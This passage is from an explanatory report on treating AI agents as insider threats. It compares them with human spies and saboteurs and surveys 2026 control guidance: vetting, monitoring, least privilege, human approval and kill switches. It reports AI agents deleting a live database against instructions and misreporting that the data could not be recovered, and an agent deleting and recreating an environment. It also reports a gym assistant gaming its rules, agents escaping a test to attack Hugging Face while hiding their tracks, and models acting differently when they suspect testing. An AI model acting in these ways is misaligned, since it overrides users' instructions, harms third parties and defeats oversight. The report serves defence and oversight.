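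Background checks had given little warning. Employers had checked 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing of concern. In the other 12%, employers hired the person despite at least one problem. The checks may still have kept out other fraudsters, because anyone employers turned away is not in the data. But 88% of the perpetrators had never been charged with fraud, so most had no criminal record of fraud to find.

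Frauds by ordinary employees cost a median of $50,000 and lasted eight months, while those by owners and executives cost $475,000 and lasted 23 months. Senior people have access to more money, and fewer colleagues can question them.

### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen, the FBI official who sold secrets to Moscow, had access to some of the US government's most sensitive files. He spied in three periods between 1979 and 2001, and at least three of the people he betrayed were executed. The FBI's security programme relied on trusting employees to stay loyal throughout their careers, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

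In 25 years, the FBI never gave Hanssen a lie-detector test or asked for details of his finances. It repeated his background check once, after 20 years, and did not resolve the concerns it raised. He deposited much of his Soviet cash in an account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. The FBI's computer system could record what he looked up. Nobody reviewed these records unless there was already an allegation, so he was able to search repeatedly for his own name to see whether he was under investigation.

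Colleagues saw that Hanssen was careless with secrets, but nobody recorded his security breaches in his personnel or security file. In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because no procedure required anyone to pass it on.

The FBI knew by late 1986 that it had lost its two most important Soviet sources. Its investigators could not work out who had seen the relevant files because document control was so poor. In the 1990s they became convinced that the spy was a particular CIA officer, whom the FBI later exonerated. They didn't open even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee until late 2000, when the bureau received information identifying Hanssen. The information came from Russian records that American intelligence had obtained. The FBI arrested him in February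 2001, two months before he had to retire.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was often reckless and no master spy. He went undetected for so long because the FBI's security was weak and its investigators were reluctant to suspect their own organisation. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that having to disclose his finances would have deterred him most. A convicted spy's account of his motives is weak evidence, and he also called espionage an addiction. A lie-detector test might not have stopped him, since Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who also spied for Moscow, had passed such tests (Bunn and Sagan, 2014, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*).

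### Edward Snowden and two cases of software sabotage

Snowden worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. He counts as an insider here because he used legitimate access in a way the agency had forbidden, though many people regard him as a whistleblower. The NSA's safeguards did not stop him before he flew to Hong Kong, and the public learned his name because he chose to reveal it. The agency had trusted system administrators to handle sensitive material alone. Soon after the leak, its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for them.

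Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio company that reduced his responsibilities in a 2018 reorganisation. He hid destructive code in its systems, and when the company put him on leave in 2019 and disabled his account, the code locked out thousands of users. The company had trusted him to run code that apparently nobody else had examined. Engineers investigating crashes traced the code to his account. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and he was sentenced to four years in prison that August.

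In December 2025, American prosecutors charged twin brothers with conspiring to destroy about 96 databases of government information. They alleged that the deletions began minutes after a government contractor fired both men, and that the company had closed one brother's account but overlooked the other's. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes a decade earlier, so a background check could have found a serious warning. If the allegations are right, the missing databases made the sabotage obvious.

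### Why organisations overlook warnings

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites, but took many of its examples from armies, banks and intelligence agencies. The examples show how experienced organisations made similar mistakes. Because Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which security had failed, the guide can't show how often the same habits do no harm.

One mistake is to assume that insiders are a problem only in other organisations. Indira Gandhi's security staff reorganised her protection in 1984 to stop attackers from outside, but two of her own guards killed her. Organisations that screen their staff carefully are especially prone to this mistake, because they have reason to tell employees how loyal they all are. Managers may also overlook the guards, who committed 41% of insider thefts in one database of crimes at guarded sites.

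Organizations can also fail to act on obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His official evaluations were all positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and his superiors knew that he would soon transfer to another base and no longer be their responsibility. Two counterterrorism offices also knew that he was writing to a foreign extremist, but each thought the other was monitoring the messages.

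In a study of software sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal or demotion. Like the fraud figures, these percentages leave out everyone who behaved oddly or lost a job without damaging anything. They are still some reason for a company to be especially careful about an employee's access when it dismisses them, which the twins' employer allegedly failed to do.

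Managers also put too much faith in a single safeguard. Researchers could defeat all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tested without inspectors noticing. Staff at a Russian nuclear institute switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in the next building kept triggering it, so every employee would have known which day to choose for a theft.

Bunn and Sagan warn against focusing only on prevention. An organisation that believes it is completely secure has little reason to practise what it would do after an insider succeeds.

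### Before and after giving trust

Martin and Mercer distinguish personnel security measures taken before an organisation decides to trust someone from those taken afterwards. Pre-trust measures include checks on identity, criminal records, work history and debts. In-trust measures include monitoring, confidential channels for reporting concerns, and support for staff in difficulty. Both rest on what Martin and Mercer call foundations, including governance and the organisation's culture. The FBI did an initial background check on Hanssen, but its in-trust measures were weak, and no central office was responsible for collecting concerns about an employee.

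They also describe insiders using five main characteristics, which they think apply to AI systems too. The table uses these to compare Hanssen with an imagined AI agent that acquired a harmful goal in training.

| Characteristic | Hanssen | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality (how deliberate the harm is) | Deliberate | Hard to establish, though it may plan its actions |
| External influence | He volunteered, and Moscow then paid him | None, unless someone tampers with its data or instructions |
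| Covertness | He hid his spying for over 20 years | Depends on whether hiding serves its goal |
| Timing (when the inclination arose) | He began about three years after joining | Before the organisation deployed it |
| Access | Far more than his work required | Whatever its permissions allow |

For AI agents, Martin and Mercer add vulnerability to manipulation, the ability to act on physical objects, and whether anyone can hold the insider accountable.

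The most useful difference between human insiders and AI models may be when the problem starts. Most known human insiders turned against their employer after joining, so vetting them beforehand could reveal little. A model whose training went wrong already has the problem on its first day, and a sufficiently good test could in principle reveal it. The organisation still needs to keep testing, because, as Martin and Mercer note, an AI system may also change after deployment as it encounters new data or as well-meaning developers keep editing its instructions.

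Martin and Mercer admit that the evidence behind all this is thin, and practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of who will become an insider. Traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, is a little more positive, describing better understanding of some types of threat but significant gaps in others. An organisation that copies personnel security measures for its AI agents should therefore test whether each one works, as it should for its staff.

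### Vetting an AI agent

Evaluating a model before deployment is the closest equivalent to vetting a job applicant. An employer can interview an applicant a few times, but can test a model in thousands of staged situations. The results also apply to every copy of that model given the same instructions and tools.

Repetition makes it possible to put a number on what a clean result means. If a model misbehaves in a share q of situations, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

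(1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 0.1% and n at 3,000, the chance that every test comes back clean is about 5%. A hospital that sees 3,000 clean results can be fairly confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 such situations. But if the hospital gives its agents a million tasks, a rate just below that would still mean nearly 1,000 bad acts. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million tests.

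The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that the model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. Some models have behaved differently. Background checks have an advantage because they cover years in which an applicant was living an ordinary life and mostly not trying to impress a future employer. A new model has no such history, although Martin and Mercer suggest that a public body could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems.

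Whoever runs the tests needs to be independent. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, a contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. The guards' performance earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses, according to Bunn and Sagan. An AI developer that tests its own model before selling it has a similar interest in a good result.

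More capable models are harder to vet. They are likely to be better at telling a test from real work, and they will be given longer and more varied tasks, which are hard to imitate. Testers may also not recognise a subtle bad act. For example, a hospital can easily test whether an agent will change a patient's address without permission, but testing how it would behave during six months of redesigning the hospital's security is much harder.

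### Looking for warning signs in an AI agent

Most of the fraud study's warning signs concern a person's life outside work or feelings about the job, and have no direct equivalent in an AI agent, so the security officer has to look at what the agent does with its access.

Some of Hanssen's conduct would be a warning sign in an AI agent too. He looked up files that his work did not require and checked whether anyone was investigating him. Simple software could have flagged his searches for his own name, but no one had set it up to do so. A hospital could flag an agent that reads the settings of its own monitoring system when its task is to repair the appointment calendar.

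The hospital could also learn how informative a sign is, which fraud examiners can't do from their cases. It could give several models the same task and count how often each one reads those settings. If nearly all of them do, because any repair requires opening the folder that contains the settings, the sign is useless. If one model reads them 50 times as often as the rest, the hospital should find out why. The results might not hold for the next model, so the hospital would have to repeat the test for each new version.

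In their earlier commentary for the think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer predicted that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, partly because AI insiders are better at spotting patterns. This seems likely for harm hidden in the work itself, such as a flaw in a program. A more capable agent could make the flaw look like an ordinary mistake and need fewer suspicious steps to create it. The prediction is less convincing for unusual use of access, because an organisation can record every file an agent opens. More capable AI also helps defenders, because they can have another model read all the logs, whereas no FBI supervisor could have read everything Hanssen looked up.

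### Who would report an AI agent?

Tips are the hardest detection method to replace. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of those tips, so employees' tips uncovered nearly a quarter of all the cases. If AI agents take over a department, there may be no employee left to notice something odd.

Other agents could report what they see. An honest agent might be better at this than Hasan's colleagues were, since it has no friendships or career to protect. But copies of a misaligned model may not report one another. Martin and Mercer propose having models from different companies check each other's work, though those models may miss the same problems.

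People outside the department can still notice the results. In a hospital, a nurse may see an implausible dose and a supplier may query a payment. They need an easy way to report what they notice and someone with a duty to follow it up, or the report may lead to no action, as happened when Hanssen's brother-in-law reported him. As agents become more capable, fewer people will be able to tell a strange decision from a clever one, so the hospital should encourage staff to report things they merely don't understand. That would produce more false alarms, which somebody would need time to deal with.

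The ways the best-known insiders were discovered may not help with AI workers either. Hanssen's employer identified him from another country's records, but an AI agent acting on its own goals has no foreign government paying it and keeping records. Snowden named himself, which a misaligned agent would seldom have reason to do. Lu's code was discovered because it caused damage, but a latent defect might not cause any for years.

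When damage appears, investigators will need to know which agents could have caused it. The FBI failed at this in the 1980s because it couldn't establish who had seen its files. A hospital should therefore record which model wrote each program and the instructions and permissions behind every change to its systems, and keep those records for as long as the systems are in use.

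## Which of these practices are organisations applying to AI agents?

For much of 2026, governments and large companies recommended that organisations control AI agents more like employees with sensitive access. Most of their documents set out plans or advice, and what organisations actually do has become public mainly when something went wrong.

### Microsoft's proposal

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026) that companies treat every advanced AI model they use as an insider risk. He argued, without assuming that models are malicious, that any capable worker with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and that a company should be ready for both.

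Engineers can't yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights the way they could trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code. Nadella concluded that a company using a model can't rely on the developer's assurances about it, and that the company remains responsible for what the model does. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that one company may supply the model but its customer decides what the model can access.

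This requires controls outside the model, such as access limits that don't depend on the agent choosing to obey. Nadella traced the idea to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

The essay lists seven principles, and most have a close equivalent in the workplace.

| Principle | What it requires | Workplace equivalent |
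|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | No important result depends on one model, and no model checks its own work. | A second person checks the books. |
| Observe everything | Every meaningful action leaves a readable record that nobody can alter. | The till records every sale. |
| Verifiability | The company keeps testing the whole system, including how it copes with attacks. | Auditors make surprise visits. |
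| Independent controls | The company using the model decides what it can access. | The employer holds the keys. |
| Independent auditability | The model does not control the evidence used to judge it. | Someone outside the transaction counts the stock. |
| Containment | An authorised person can stop the model in the middle of a task. | A manager suspends an employee and cancels their passwords. |
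| Incident disclosure | The company tells those affected what failed and shares the lessons. | Employers report serious accidents. |

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 patient records to a new system and someone stops it after 4,000. Doctors who look in only one system will miss some patients' allergies. The hospital needs a way to finish or undo the move safely, which is easier if the agent works through approved procedures like those Clark and Wilson proposed for banks.

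Nadella also said that people must be able to read a model's reasoning and called this non-negotiable, though he admitted that what a model writes may not reflect its actual reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's, so a company that insisted on this condition might have to give up using some of the most capable models.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice. Its report *Responsible AI in 2026* describes how the company turns lessons from governing its own AI into tools for other organisations, including those that build on its platforms. Microsoft also sells access to several developers' models, so it would benefit if customers used more than one and bought their controls separately. This is a good reason to be sceptical about particular products, but a weaker objection to the principles, because government security agencies with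 nothing to sell recommend much the same. Nadella wrote that organisations are only now beginning to apply these principles to AI, and gave no figures for Microsoft's own progress.

### A code of conduct for models

Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models a month earlier, on 14 September. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the draft's "single overriding objective" is that people keep meaningful control over AI. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). The last rule addresses the danger that a model will do something harmful to complete its task.

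When Microsoft released its code of conduct, it was not yet using the code in training (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft opened the code to public comment for six weeks and promised a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide the models it develops from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models, so it would not protect customers who use another developer's model through Microsoft.

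Most employers have a code of conduct for their staff, but the fraud figures give little reason to think such a code prevents much fraud by itself. A code for AI models could do more because the developer can train the model to follow it, though the model might learn to hide violations instead.

Microsoft's draft mentions monitoring, limits on deployment and incident response as protection in addition to the code. Training is meant to make the model follow the rule against resisting shutdown, while Nadella's emergency brake is supposed to work even if the model resists. A company needs the brake because it can't be sure the training succeeded.

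The draft also rejects legal personhood and rights for AI. Microsoft therefore seems unlikely to offer its models the kind of deal Redwood Research has proposed, in which a misaligned AI earns money for cooperating.

### Insider rules written for people

The US government has had formal insider-threat programmes for years, but designed them for human staff. Pistillo and colleagues found in a 2026 memorandum for Apollo Research that most of the relevant policies refer to "a person" or define an insider as "personnel". An AI model that reads classified files may therefore fall outside these programmes altogether, whereas a human analyst must meet a common set of guidelines before getting access and then undergo continuous vetting.

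The gap matters more as the government uses more AI. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has put AI models on classified networks. More than 1.3 million people have used its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, where staff can create agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend that the government test each model adversarially, in conditions like those of its intended job, to find out whether it would misuse its access. They also recommend that the government monitor models continuously, so that it can report and block harmful attempts, and adopt control measures that prevent harm from a model that gets past both the tests and the monitoring. The memorandum adds that agencies should decide in advance which behaviours would make a model lose its access, and should keep checking a model after buying it.

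Ordinary computer security rules still apply to the systems that AI models run on, even when the definition of an insider doesn't cover the models themselves. The greater danger is that nobody is clearly responsible for a model that behaves oddly. An insider-risk office and a computer security office could each leave it to the other, as two counterterrorism offices did with Nidal Hasan's messages.

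Replacing "person" with "entity" in the policies would settle who is responsible, but the procedures would also need rewriting because some checks, such as investigating bank accounts, don't apply to AI agents. One part of the official definition already fits AI well because it covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". An agency could therefore act without first deciding whether an AI agent was misaligned or mistaken.

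The memorandum is a proposal from a private organisation that itself tests AI models. It has no official force.

### Advice from six security agencies

The most detailed government guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a list of approved agents. They also recommend regularly comparing the list with the agents actually running and refusing access to any that are not on it. Auditors similarly compare a payroll with the people at their desks to find invented employees.

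The guidance applies least privilege strictly. Credentials for sensitive actions should be temporary, and the system should check an agent's permission for every request, because the right permissions may change while the agent is running. Agents must not be able to change their own permissions.

To separate duties, the agencies suggest dividing the work between agents that plan, agents that read information and agents that act on it. In one of their examples of what can happen without this separation, a company gives an agent permission to change files on every computer so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying evidence in logs that the employee had no right to delete.

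Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The agent in the example has a permission that the employee lacks, and it uses that permission on the employee's behalf without checking whether it should. The agent isn't misaligned, and the records would show a trusted agent doing something it had permission to do. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

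They also require more approval for actions with higher stakes. Several agents should agree before an action with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve when the stakes are high. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. However, a vote among copies of one model may add little protection.

New agents should start with limited access and be given more as the organisation learns how they behave, like employees on probation. Until security practices mature, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Government practice already seems to have gone further, since the National Security Agency, which helped write this advice, reportedly uses AI models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

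The agencies' recommendations are not binding, and a disclaimer describes the material as general. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, also advisory, suggests live monitoring, alerts and ways to halt agents. Some older laws do apply, however. Companies traded in the US must still control their financial transactions when an agent does the bookkeeping.

### Accidents and the rules that followed

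In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database containing records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him the data could not be restored.

No technical limit stopped the agent from changing the live database while it was developing the application, so Lemkin's instruction worked only if the agent obeyed it. Programmers normally work on a separate copy of the database so that their mistakes don't affect customers. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

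Amazon had a similar problem that December, when a cloud service that helps customers examine their spending was unavailable in part of China for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts can be right, since the agent used permissions that a person had set.

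According to the newspaper, the change did not need a second person's approval, as it normally would have. Amazon then made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business would also require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of this report, including how much AI had contributed to the outages.

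In both cases, the evidence fits error better than misalignment. Neither agent is known to have had a goal of its own that the deletion served. An agent that wrongly reports that data is lost may be hiding something, but it may also have made another mistake.

A case that is harder to classify occurred at an Australian gym, where a customer asked an AI assistant to book classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. The assistant pursued the customer's goal but treated the gym's rules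 and another customer's place as obstacles. The gym's system seems to have lacked an ordinary access limit, since a customer should not be able to edit the waiting list.

Misalignment is much more plausible in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped an OpenAI security test. According to BNN Bloomberg, about 700 agents took part, and they sometimes tried to cover their tracks. Breaking into another company's systems and researching how to falsify the records takes many deliberate steps, whereas an agent can delete the wrong file by accident. The missing safeguard was monitoring, which OpenAI has since introduced.

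An organisation needs to know whether an agent was careless or misaligned because the remedies differ. A clearer instruction helps only if the agent was trying to do what its user wanted, while a separate development database protects against both kinds of agent.

### The cost of asking a person

Compulsory approval is hard to keep up, even if it is easy to announce after an accident. Suppose an engineer directs 40 agents, each agent asks for approval six times an hour, and each request takes two minutes to review. Reviewing all 240 requests would take eight hours for every hour the agents run. Someone who did nothing else could review at most 30 an hour.

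Delays become serious before the reviewer reaches that limit. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins as

t × ρ/(1 − ρ),

where t is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With two-minute reviews, an agent waits two minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time. It waits 18 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and 38 minutes at 95%. A manager who sees agents standing idle for 38 minutes to get a two-minute decision will want to drop the approval step, or will want the reviewer to hurry.

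Organisations have already begun to rely less on human review of AI agents' actions. Anthropic replaced most approval requests in its programming agent with an automated check after finding that users approved nearly all the requests. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that the agents' logs may be too long and repetitive to be very useful.

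Requiring senior approval worsens the bottleneck, because fewer people are qualified to give it. A senior engineer might spend an hour a day reviewing the work of five colleagues. If agents multiplied those colleagues' output by ten, reviewing it equally thoroughly would take ten hours a day. The company would then have to add senior engineers, review less thoroughly or have its agents do less work.

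The engineer with 40 agents could reasonably spend half the working day reviewing requests, which is enough time for 15 an hour, or about one in 16. The organisation therefore has to decide which requests need review. The six agencies recommend sorting actions by how much damage they could do, how likely that damage is, and whether anyone could reverse the action. By this standard, an agent would need approval to delete the appointment system but not to correct a patient's appointment.

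Making more actions reversible also reduces the number that need approval. If a hospital keeps backups that its agents can't reach and tests those backups regularly, it can let agents change many records without approval. Backups can't undo a leak, so the hospital would still want a person to approve any large transfer of patient data.

### Do these measures reduce harm?

Very little evidence shows how much these measures reduce harm in organisations that adopt them. The case for limiting access is the strongest because an agent that can't reach the live database, for example, can't delete it, provided the limit has no gaps. Software blocked every criminal command in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, which supports this case, although a simulated town is much simpler than a company.

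The evidence on monitoring is more limited. Anthropic studied its automated check, and OpenAI estimated how early it would now notice an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Both companies were assessing their own systems, and neither measured how much damage customers avoided.

Amazon has not published a comparison of outages before and after it reportedly made approval by senior staff compulsory. Such a comparison could mislead, because companies tend to introduce rules after an unusually bad period, and the next few months would probably be better even if the rule did nothing.

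The official advice is based mainly on experience with older computer systems and human staff. The Australian Signals Directorate does not estimate how much harm its recommendations would prevent, and warns that current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to confirm that an agent is secure. Pistillo and colleagues write that the US government has dealt successfully with human insiders, but the cases they list include Robert Hanssen and Edward Snowden. Adapting the government's insider-threat programmes for AI may still be sensible, but their record does not prove that they will work.

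A large company could test a new rule, such as compulsory approval, by introducing it in randomly chosen teams first. Suppose it introduces the rule in 50 of its 100 teams, and a team without the rule has a serious accident with an agent once in ten years on average. After a year, the company would expect about five accidents in the 50 teams without the rule. If the rule prevented half the accidents, it would expect two or three in the 50 teams with it, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

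The company would learn more by counting frequent, minor failures, such as changes that somebody had to reverse. It could also share its records of serious accidents with other companies, as Nadella's disclosure principle would require, so that they have enough cases to compare. These counts would mostly measure protection against mistakes, because a patient misaligned agent would rarely appear in them.
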